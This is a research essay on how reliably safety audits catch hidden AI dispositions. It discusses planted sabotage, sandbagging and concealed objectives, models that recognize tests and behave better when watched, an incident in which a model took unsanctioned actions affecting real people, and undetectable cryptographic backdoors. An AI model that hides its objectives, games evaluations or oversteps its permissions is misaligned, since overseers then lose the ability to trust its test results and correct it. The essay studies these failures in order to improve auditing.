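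### Why a planted behavior is not a counterexample

Differential privacy is a claim about every dataset, so Tramèr and colleagues could refute the claim for Backpropagation Clipping with a single strange canary.

If a developer claims that a model sabotages fewer than one task in a million, that claim doesn't cover a copy that someone trained to sabotage. The claim may therefore still be true whether or not auditors find the sabotage in the copy. But if they miss it, a clean report from them on the original is weaker evidence.

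Planted behaviors measure an audit's sensitivity, which is the share of unsafe dispositions it finds. Applying that figure to the original model assumes that any unsafe dispositions the model picked up naturally are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

Under this assumption, a safety tester who plants behaviors that are easy to find will measure a high sensitivity, and may then trust a clean audit of the original model too much. In a privacy audit, by contrast, a poor choice of canary only lowers the measured privacy loss.

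The sensitivity s determines how much a clean audit should change someone's mind. Suppose one in ten models at a laboratory has a hidden unsafe disposition, and the audit never raises a false alarm. The probability that a model has such a disposition despite a clean audit is

0.1 · (1 − s) / (0.1 · (1 − s) + 0.9)

With a sensitivity of 99%, the probability falls from 10% to 0.1%. With 86% it falls to 1.5%, and with 22% only to 8%.

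### How many plants an audit has to find

If an audit finds all n planted behaviors, the lower limit on its sensitivity at 95% confidence is

lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the same calculation as the rule of three, applied to misses instead of failures. If an audit finds all 20 planted behaviors, the lower limit on its sensitivity is 86%. Showing a sensitivity of at least 99% takes 299 planted behaviors without a miss, or 473 with one miss.

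Researchers can build that many test models. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) list 682 models with planted behaviors, which they made to train an auditing tool. But the formula also requires the planted behaviors to be independent random draws from the population of dispositions that the auditor might face, and nobody has a list of those dispositions. Planting 299 variations on flattery, for example, would show how well the audit finds flattery but not how well it finds other behaviors.

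### Error seeding in software

Software testers have long used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. In the Mills model, someone inserts known errors into a program at random, and testers then search for errors of both kinds. If they find the same share of planted and natural errors, then

total natural errors ≈ natural errors found · (errors planted / planted errors found)

Suppose a company plants 50 errors in a program, and its testers find 40 of them along with 120 natural ones. They found 80% of the planted errors, so the 120 are probably about 80% of the natural errors. The estimated total of natural errors is therefore 150, with 30 not yet found. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to put correct confidence limits on such estimates.

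A related method needs no planted errors. Biologists estimate an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. GeeksforGeeks' *Mills’ Error Seeding Model* describes a version for software with two testers who search the same program separately:

total errors ≈ (errors found by A · errors found by B) / errors found by both

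If tester A finds 30 errors, tester B finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together they have found 38 different errors, so about 12 remain unfound.

Both methods assume that every error is equally likely to be found. Suppose the program has 50 easy errors, of which A finds 60% and B finds 40%, and 100 hard errors that neither can find. On average, A will again find 30, B will find 20, and 12 will be on both lists. The estimate is still 50, although the true total is 150. Two AI auditors built on similar models might well miss the same dispositions, which would make their agreement look more reassuring than it is.

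The Mills formula has another problem when the audit finds no natural errors: it estimates that there are none, even if the audit missed 45 of the 50 planted errors. In this case it is better to use the sensitivity directly. If a model has k unsafe dispositions, and the audit finds each one independently with probability s, the chance of missing them all is (1 − s)^k. With a sensitivity of 86%, this is 14% for one disposition and 2% for two. An audit that finds none would be strong evidence against two or more, but it couldn't rule out a single one at 95% confidence.

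### Games with blind auditors

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with a planted behavior. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

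These were four attempts to find one planted behavior, so the result can't show how often the same teams would find others. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that the game is also hard to repeat with people, because nobody can play again after learning the answer and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing. One agent solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the same game while developing this agent, so the agent might do worse on a new game. Another agent, which probes a model for many kinds of misbehavior, found 7 of 10 other planted behaviors, although a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

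*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. In sandbagging, a model hides how capable it is. One team trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. The team could also add distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

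After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three benign models. They then spent another 80 person-hours with permission to retrain the models and found the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than flipping coins. A test of sensitivity has to include benign models, because an auditor who flagged every model would have caught both sandbaggers.

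Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to avoid detection, and added two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly.

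Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual transcripts, it almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two. But it lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of transcripts, because even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

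The table shows how little such small numbers can establish.

| Audit | Plants found | Lower limit on sensitivity, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent for many kinds of misbehavior | 7 of 10 | 39% |
| Taylor and colleagues, before retraining | 1 of 2 | 2.5% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, person and agent | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, agent alone | 1 of 3 | 1.7% |

Even the perfect score is compatible with an audit that misses 63% of such saboteurs. The calculation also treats the planted models as independent draws, which is optimistic for three saboteurs made from the same model with the same target. Taylor and colleagues say they can't offer statistical guarantees with ten models (including five from a practice game) and one team of auditors.

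### A benchmark with 56 planted models

*AuditBench* has many more planted behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14, such as flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off code that only fits the test cases as a real solution. They trained each behavior into the open model Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Half of the models learned the behavior from example conversations, and half from invented documents describing it.

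The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them to keep quiet, using either a milder or a stronger method. According to a summary of *AuditBench*, before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one additional tool, then had to make ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

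The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has another model write many fragments of plain text for the tested model to continue, which can lead the tested model to reveal things it conceals when acting as an assistant. Shenoy and colleagues later reached 59% with an "introspection adapter", a small add-on they trained to make models describe their own planted behaviors.

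Success rates varied widely around these averages. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% when the model had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and in that setting no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Success also depended on the behavior. Using only chat, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64.

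The overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which planted behaviors the benchmark includes. A developer who used only the training method that is easiest to audit could report more than twice the sensitivity of one who used only the hardest. The agent ran 896 audits with each tool, but they covered only 14 behaviors, so the effective sample size for predicting how it would do on a fifteenth is closer to 14.

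*AuditBench* also can't measure false alarms the way a game with benign models can, because every model had a planted behavior and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

### When the plant doesn't take

An audit may miss a planted behavior because the planting didn't work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models before using them to test a new auditing method. The researchers registered two requirements in advance. Each model had to show its planted behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and had to show it more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B, by more than 20 percentage points after allowing for sampling error. Only seven of the 13 passed. The new method worked on all seven, which gives a lower limit of 65% on its sensitivity.

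Screening makes the test of an auditing method fair, but it removes the behaviors a model shows least often. An audit of 2,100 conversations has about a 0.2% chance of including a behavior that occurs in one conversation in a million. Auditors can raise this chance by creating situations that provoke the behavior, but only if they guess those situations correctly. A sensitivity measured on behaviors that appear half the time shouldn't be applied to much rarer ones.

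A test setup can also reveal planted flaws by accident. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model searched medical prediction models for planted flaws. The researchers fixed their plan and judging rules before training any of the prediction models, but a review before the real test still found two problems. One planted flaw had almost no effect, and error messages exposed the layer of code that added the flaws, so the auditor could have succeeded by reading an error message. The researchers replaced the weak flaw and hid that part of the messages.

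### Are planted behaviors easier to find than natural ones?

Nobody can measure this directly, because the natural dispositions that audits miss are unknown. The available evidence compares different kinds of planted model.

Some evidence suggests that commonly used planted behaviors are too easy to detect. Researchers usually create them by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on a small range of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of 33 such models with that of the original models, using only the first five tokens of random web pages unrelated to the planted behavior. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training. In a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, for example, the difference translated into words such as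 "culinary".

An AI auditor with access to these differences was more than twice as good as one that could only chat with the models at identifying the general aim of the training, and more than 30 times as good at identifying the details. Cloud and Slocum (2025) report a similar experience in *Narrow finetuning is different*. Slocum planted false facts to test auditors, but the facts were so prominent in the model's internal activity that the test was too easy.

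Shenoy and colleagues normally train their introspection adapter on an ordinary model and then use it on copies with planted behaviors. For two behaviors, they also trained it on a model that already had the behavior. The adapter then reported the behavior in 8% to 10% of responses, compared with 22% to 26% when the behavior was planted later. A behavior that a model acquires during its main training would also be present before the adapter is trained, so a tool like this may find it less often than one planted afterward. But both behaviors tested were planted, and two are too few to support a general rule.

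Other evidence suggests that some planted behaviors are harder to find than natural ones would be. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models had no plan to reveal. A model that decides for itself to sandbag might disclose its plan in its written reasoning.

Careless training can also damage a test model in ways that make it harder to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The original researchers had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no", and when an auditor asked one to explain a decision, it gave no reasons. Wang and colleagues also tested 19 other models with a technique that translates internal activity into words. The technique revealed the planted behavior more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge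 (correlation 0.76).

In the most careful comparison (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in small models: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then made more models by distillation, in which an ordinary model learns the quirk from the answers of a model that already has it.

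One of their auditing tools was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An AI investigator using this tool identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves traces of its unnatural examples, while a distilled model learns from more ordinary text.

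Szablewski and colleagues also tested a common remedy for planted behaviors that are too easy to find: mixing unrelated text into the training data. Minder and colleagues had found that this removed most of the traces. In Szablewski and colleagues' eight comparisons, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

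These experiments used models with about a billion parameters, far smaller than those developers audit before release, but they are still a serious problem for the assumption of equal difficulty. If two models can show the same quirk equally often and an audit can still expose it 2.5 times as often in one as in the other, there is little reason to expect an audit to expose a natural disposition at either rate.

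### Building harder plants

Testers can respond by making planted behaviors harder to find, just as privacy auditors design better canaries. If an audit finds even the hardest plants, its users need only assume that natural dispositions are no harder to find, which is easier to defend than assuming they are equally hard.

Distillation can make harder plants with few resources. Adding the behavior to the data for one of the model's original training stages takes more resources, but it produced some of the hardest models to audit in the experiments by Szablewski and colleagues. Testers can also ask a separate team to defeat the auditors, as Taylor and colleagues did. This is safer than letting the developer choose the plants, since a developer who wants a good result has a reason to choose easy ones.

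Planting behaviors that are harder to find lowers the measured sensitivity, which makes the conclusions more cautious, but it isn't clear how hard to find they should be. For a privacy auditor, the proven privacy limit shows how much more a better canary could reveal. Safety testers have no such figure for the natural disposition that is hardest to find. If they trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a random 20-character password, almost any audit based on conversations would miss the behavior, and the measured sensitivity of zero would reveal little about how well the audit finds anything else. It is more informative to report results separately for each level of difficulty, as *AuditBench* does for its four training methods.

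Treutlein and colleagues propose three harder versions of their saboteurs. One would make its work slightly worse in ways that look like honest mistakes, so that no single transcript would be strong evidence against it. Another would be trained to hide its intentions. The last would recognize an audit and behave well until it was over.

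## Does a test result hold for a model that can recognize tests?

A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test could pass millions of trials and still fail often in use. Running more trials would only measure its test behavior more precisely. To estimate its failure rate in use, a tester has to know how different the test contexts are from real ones. Differential privacy offers a way to express this difference, because it limits how well anyone can tell two situations apart.

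### From the test rate to the rate in use

In a privacy guarantee, the two situations are training with a person's record and training without it. Here they are two populations of contexts, those in the test and those in real use. For any set S of contexts, let T(S) be the probability that a test context belongs to S, and R(S) the probability that a real one does. The two populations are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every S,

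R(S) ≤ e^ε · T(S) + δ

and the same holds with R and T exchanged. The failure rates then satisfy

failure rate in use ≤ e^ε · failure rate in the test + δ

The proof is short:

1. Let q(c) be the probability that the model fails in context c. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and count a failure whenever q(c) is greater than u. This happens with probability q(c), so the failure rates stay the same.
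2. For any fixed u, the contexts that count as failures form a set S, so R(S) ≤ e^ε · T(S) + δ.
3. Average both sides over all values of u. R(S) averages to the failure rate in use, and T(S) to the failure rate in the test.

We call e^ε the transfer factor. Suppose a model completes 6 million test trials without a failure, which gives an upper limit of 0.5 in a million on its failure rate in testing. If ε is 0.1, the transfer factor is about 1.1, and the limit for real use is 0.55 in a million plus δ.

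The proof assumes that the model's behavior depends only on the context, so that q(c) is the same in the test and in use. The context must therefore include everything the model can perceive, including the date, file names and how quickly a tool responds. An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its context must also include how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do.

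The software that runs the model also has to be the same in testing and deployment. Williams and colleagues suspect that a software difference caused the worst forecasting error in OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays real conversations with a new model. Comparing the contexts would not have exposed such a difference.

### What δ has to cover

Suppose S is the set of all contexts that occur in real use but never in the test. Then T(S) is zero and the inequality becomes R(S) ≤ δ, so δ must be at least as large as the share of real use that the test leaves out. If the model fails in every one of those contexts, its failure rate in real use is at least that share, no matter how many test trials it passes.

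This means δ has to be smaller than the rate the tester wants to certify. A δ of one in 100,000, which is common in private training, is too large to support a claim of one in a million. In the example with 6 million clean trials, the claim holds only if δ is below 0.45 in a million.

This condition can be hard to meet even when the test uses real conversations. OpenAI's simulation excluded every conversation with an attached file. If 1% of messages had attachments, a developer who used the simulation to support a claim about all ChatGPT traffic would need a δ of at least 1%. The developer could limit the claim to conversations without attachments, or test the others separately.

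Other omissions are harder to notice. A model might misbehave only when someone uses a certain phrase or mentions an event that happened after the test. A kind of context that makes up one in a million real conversations has a 26% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 300,000, so comparing samples of that size can't show that δ is small enough.

### Measuring the difference with a detector

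A tester can look for a lower bound on ε as a privacy auditor does, by trying to tell the two populations apart. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's conversations from real traffic, the deployment simulation and several sets of tests. They gave each complete conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked that copy whether the conversation was real traffic or a test. Other monitors checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test or was reasoning about how people oversee it.

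| Source of the conversations | Detector says "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Williams and colleagues don't calculate transfer factors, but their percentages give lower bounds. For the scheming tests, let S be the conversations that the detector calls real. These make up 94.62% of real traffic and 0.01% of the tests. Ignoring δ,

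e^ε ≥ 94.62 / 0.01 ≈ 9,500

For the simulation, let S be the conversations that the detector calls tests:

e^ε ≥ 5.38 / 5.12 ≈ 1.05

The lower bounds on ε are about 9.2 and 0.05, both point estimates. The 0.01% represents only about one conversation in 10,000, and allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence reduces the factor of 9,500 to about 2,000.

The bounds still apply to the contexts, even though the detector also read the model's replies. If behavior depends on the context alone, the replies can't reveal more about where a conversation came from than the context does.

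With a factor of 9,500, a model could fail in 2.8% of real conversations but in only 3 out of a million scheming tests. This would happen if it failed in 3% of the conversations that this detector calls real and never in the others. A tester who saw no failures in a million scheming tests could not rule out such a model at 95% confidence.

The factor doesn't predict that GPT-5.2 behaves like this. The detector relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py, and a model could notice these without changing its behavior. The scheming tests also differ from ordinary use because they are meant to provoke misbehavior. They are useful for finding failures, but a low failure rate on them is weak evidence of a low failure rate in ordinary use.

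The simulation's factor of 1.05 looks much better, but it is only a lower bound. A low reading does not prove that the populations are indistinguishable, because another detector might find a difference that this one missed. A low reading from a privacy audit is similarly inconclusive when a filter removes the audit's canaries.

In the table, for example, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test 2.6 times as often in real traffic as in the simulation. If the true transfer factor were 1.05 and δ were tiny, no behavior could be that much more common in real traffic. The percentages correspond to only about 54 and 21 conversations, but the factor is still about 1.7 after allowing for sampling error. A δ of 0.011% would explain the whole difference, but it is more than 100 times too large for a claim of one in a million. The difference might come from the contexts or from the software.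 Either way, a developer who multiplied the simulated rate of this behavior by 1.05 would have underestimated the real rate.

No detector can examine every possible set of contexts, but the proof uses the inequality only for sets that the tested model's own behavior picks out. A difference between test and real contexts therefore matters only if the model can detect it. This is a reason to use the model as the detector, as Williams and colleagues did, although a model may be able to detect more than it reports when asked.

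### How often models recognize tests

We can look at a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own reports. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for six models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model. In all six, the probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that it scores a random test prompt higher than a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time. If two populations are ε-indistinguishable with δ = 0, no detector can have an AUROC above e^ε/(e^ε + 1). The transfer factor between these two sets of prompts is therefore at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, in at least one direction.

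A model's output can be a poor guide to whether it has recognized a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy research institute IAPS, says the model disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer who relied on the model's comments would have concluded that awareness was falling. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to get worse, because more capable models should be better at concealing that they have recognized a test.

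Comments about being tested can also become more common for unrelated reasons. Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Opus 4.6. According to an online summary of Anthropic's findings, also called *Evaluation Awareness*, the company attributed this more to an increase in refusals and a change in their wording than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. The model's internal activity suggested that it considered the possibility of a test without saying so in about 29% of transcripts.

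Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, scores higher than earlier ones on a stricter measure of test awareness. The company uses an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge that scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognize tests.

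These percentages measure different things, so 29% and 43% don't show a trend. A model can consider that a conversation might be a test without letting that thought influence its choice. The rate in tests alone also doesn't give a transfer factor. If a model suspected a test just as often in real conversations, its suspicion would not distinguish the two. Testers need to measure both rates, as Williams and colleagues did.

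### Does recognizing a test change behavior?

A model can recognize tests perfectly and still fail at the same rate in use as in testing. The transfer inequality allows for the worst behavior that the contexts make possible, and most models may be far from that worst case. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and found that a model's ability to detect tests can differ substantially from its tendency to change its behavior because of them.

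Some evidence suggests that a model's behavior changes little when it knows only that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that stating that they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions.

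All six models did worse in these tests than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrongly stated what the test was about. The tests therefore overstated the failure rate, which may suit a tester who wants an upper limit on failures. But the tester can't count on the error going in that direction, because the same model could misread one test and correctly work out what another is testing.

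In a small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 showed a large effect in the more worrying direction, cheating much less when told that it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57% to 53%. If a tester had included the line and real users had not, Fable 5.2 would have cheated almost five times as often in use as in the test. The experiment used only one task and a line chosen because it seemed the most telling, and peralice calls the results tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a coding task with exploitable flaws that nobody had planted as a trap, although it hardly ever cheated on most of the tasks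 with planted traps.

Researchers can also directly change a model's awareness that it is being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and injecting it reduced such behavior. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers controlled the awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes a possible remedy. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The method requires access to the model's internals, and although it worked on a difference that the researchers had trained in, it might not work on one that arose on its own.

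Developers' reports often leave unclear how much awareness changes a model's behavior. cheema argues that Anthropic's document on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. The 43% figure indicates that awareness often influenced a choice, but not whether it made the choice better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

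Models also mistake real people for part of a test. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In one run it tried to attack a real software supply chain.

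Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A tester who discarded such cases would be excluding failures from the count because the model under test claimed the situation was simulated.

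Newer models behaved better in this setting. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being evaluated. We can't tell which is right from the test results alone, and the two explanations imply very different failure rates in use.

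### Triggers that no test can find

So far we have assumed that the model must work out for itself whether a context is real. In the worst case, someone builds the model to respond to a secret signal that no tester can guess. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible under the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems take too much computation to solve.

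Their most general result concerns testers with black-box access, who can submit inputs and read outputs but can't look inside the model. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check the signature. A malicious trainer can add a signature check to any model. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives whatever output the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester can't feasibly find an input that exposes the difference, because that would require forging a signature without the secret key.

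Someone who could read the model's code might notice the check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also consider white-box access, in which the tester sees the whole trained model and its training data. They prove that a malicious trainer can still plant an undetectable backdoor when using certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The trainer can use the prescribed algorithm and data and tamper only with the random numbers. The proof covers only these algorithms, which are much simpler than those used to train a large language model.

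The backdoor hardly changes the average failure rate among ordinary users, because nobody types a valid signature by accident. But if the attacker sent 2,500 signed messages a day to a service that receives 2.5 billion, those messages would add one in a million to the failure rate. None of them would resemble anything in the test, so they would all fall under δ. A single signed message would refute the claim that the model never fails in any context, and black-box testing could never find such a message.

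These results show what a malicious trainer can do, but not whether ordinary training produces such backdoors or how often anyone plants them. A model is unlikely to develop a signature check by accident. A trigger learned from its data would probably be simpler, such as a date or a phrase, and testers would have some chance of guessing it. But no black-box method can certify every possible model against hidden triggers, so a tester who wants to rule them out needs evidence about who trained the model and how.

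## What could serve as a proven upper limit on unsafe behavior?

Outside tests can't rule out every hidden trigger, so a stronger guarantee has to come from the way developers build or run a model. Privacy guarantees come from the training method. At each step, DP-SGD shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a set maximum, say 1, and adds noise with standard deviation σ to the sum of the gradients. Adding or removing one record can then move the sum by at most 1, whatever the record contains. The noisy sums with and without the record follow bell curves whose centers are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. A developer can add up the most that each step could leak and calculate a proven limit on ε before training starts.

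This calculation does not depend on the weights that training produces. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) describes two other private methods, one that trains an ordinary model and then adds noise to its parameters, and one that adds noise to the function that training minimizes. The guarantee holds for every set of outcomes, so nobody has to define a harmful leak in advance.

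Ordinary safety training has no comparable step. Rewarding a model for refusing dangerous requests usually makes dangerous answers rarer, but it doesn't cap their probability. A privacy guarantee is also easier to prove because it limits a ratio rather than an absolute rate. The safety methods whose proofs most resemble the privacy proof limit ratios too. They show that a system's failure rate is at most a certain multiple of another system's, so the developer still has to find out how often the other system fails.

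### Limiting what poisoned data can do

An attacker might add examples to the training data that teach a model to misbehave. Ma and colleagues show that differential privacy limits the effect. Let S be any set of outcomes, such as all the models with a certain backdoor. If δ = 0 and the attacker adds k records to the dataset D, then

P[M(D with k added records) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · P[M(D) ∈ S]

This is because each added record can multiply the probability by at most e^ε. The model's failure rate, averaged over the randomness of training, can also grow by at most that factor per record.

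With ε = 1 and ten poisoned records, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000. If training on clean data gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit is above 100%, so it is useless. If the clean rate is 1 in a billion, the limit is about 1 in 45,000. Guaranteeing a poisoned rate below 1 in a million requires a clean rate below 1 in 22 billion, which is too low to establish by sampling.

The theorem is more useful when the clean probability comes from counting instead of testing. Suppose an attacker picks a random password of 20 letters and digits, and wants a model that sabotages its user only in response to that password. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ such passwords. Even if clean training produced a model that responded to exactly one password, the chance that it was the attacker's would be about 1 in 7 × 10³⁵. With ε = 1, an attacker who adds 50 records therefore succeeds with a probability below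 one in 100 trillion, and needs at least 83 records to succeed every time.

These figures require δ = 0, and DP-SGD always has a positive δ. In that case the limit gains a second term:

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 1, ten records and δ = 0.00001, this term alone is 13%, however unlikely the backdoor was to begin with. Much of that 13% comes from summarizing the algorithm with only two numbers. If its proven trade-off curve is Gaussian, the same ε and δ correspond to bell curves 0.27 standard deviations apart, and with ten records they are at most 2.7 standard deviations apart. An event with a clean probability of one in a billion then has a probability of at most about 1 in 2,200.

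Ma and colleagues also attacked private training directly. Their attacks worked when the attacker could poison enough records, but had less effect than the theorem permits. As in a privacy audit, either the theorem's bound is loose or the attacks were weak.

The limit grows exponentially with kε, so it soon becomes too loose to be useful as either number increases. With ε = 8 and ten records, the factor is about 5.5 × 10³⁴. At any common ε, the theorem gives no useful limit against someone who can publish thousands of web pages that a developer will train on. The theorem also doesn't cover misbehavior learned from the clean data. If thousands of ordinary training tasks reward cheating, a model trained with a private algorithm can still learn to cheat.

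### Comparing a model with one that never saw the data

Another kind of proof limits a model's outputs instead of its training. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to limit how often a model reproduces copyrighted works from its training data. For each work, they compare the model with a "safe" model trained without that work. They call a model near access-free if, for every prompt, every work and every possible answer y,

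P(y) ≤ 2^b · P_safe(y)

where b is a number of bits that the developer considers acceptable. Adding up this inequality over all the answers that copy the work gives the same limit on the chance of copying. The safe model could copy the work only by coincidence, which is extremely unlikely for a long text.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data into two halves, with each work in only one, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each answer the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each model recites a poem from its own half 50% of the time, and otherwise writes the same ordinary text as the other model. Neither model ever recites the other's poem, so the lower probability is zero for both poems, and the combined model never recites either. The lower probabilities add up to 0.5, so rescaling doubles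 them, and no answer can be more than twice as likely as under either model.

In general the factor is 1 divided by the overlap, which is the sum of the lower probabilities. The proof depends on the rule for combining the models and holds whatever the models' weights are. Vyas and colleagues point out that the method needs no added noise, unlike most private training. Even a model whose weights contain the whole training set could satisfy their definition, as long as it doesn't output the protected works.

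The same construction could limit poisoning. If an attacker adds ten records and the developer splits the data into 11 parts and trains a model on each, at least one model is trained on none of the attacker's records. Taking the lowest probability that any of the 11 models gives each output then limits the probability of every failure relative to that clean model, even if nobody knows which one it is. But each model is trained on only a small part of the data, and the output distributions of 11 models overlap less than those of two.

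The near access-free guarantee applies to one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable word-for-word copying, and notes that the definition does not protect against a user who sends many prompts. Dangerous instructions could leak the same way, with each answer revealing a small part.

### Requiring several models to agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend this idea to a group of models in which some may be malicious. The user assumes that at least s of the models are safe but doesn't have to know which ones. The algorithm works like this:

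1. Pick one of the models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Ask every model how probable that answer was.
3. Average the s lowest probabilities, and divide by the average of all of them. Accept the answer with this probability.
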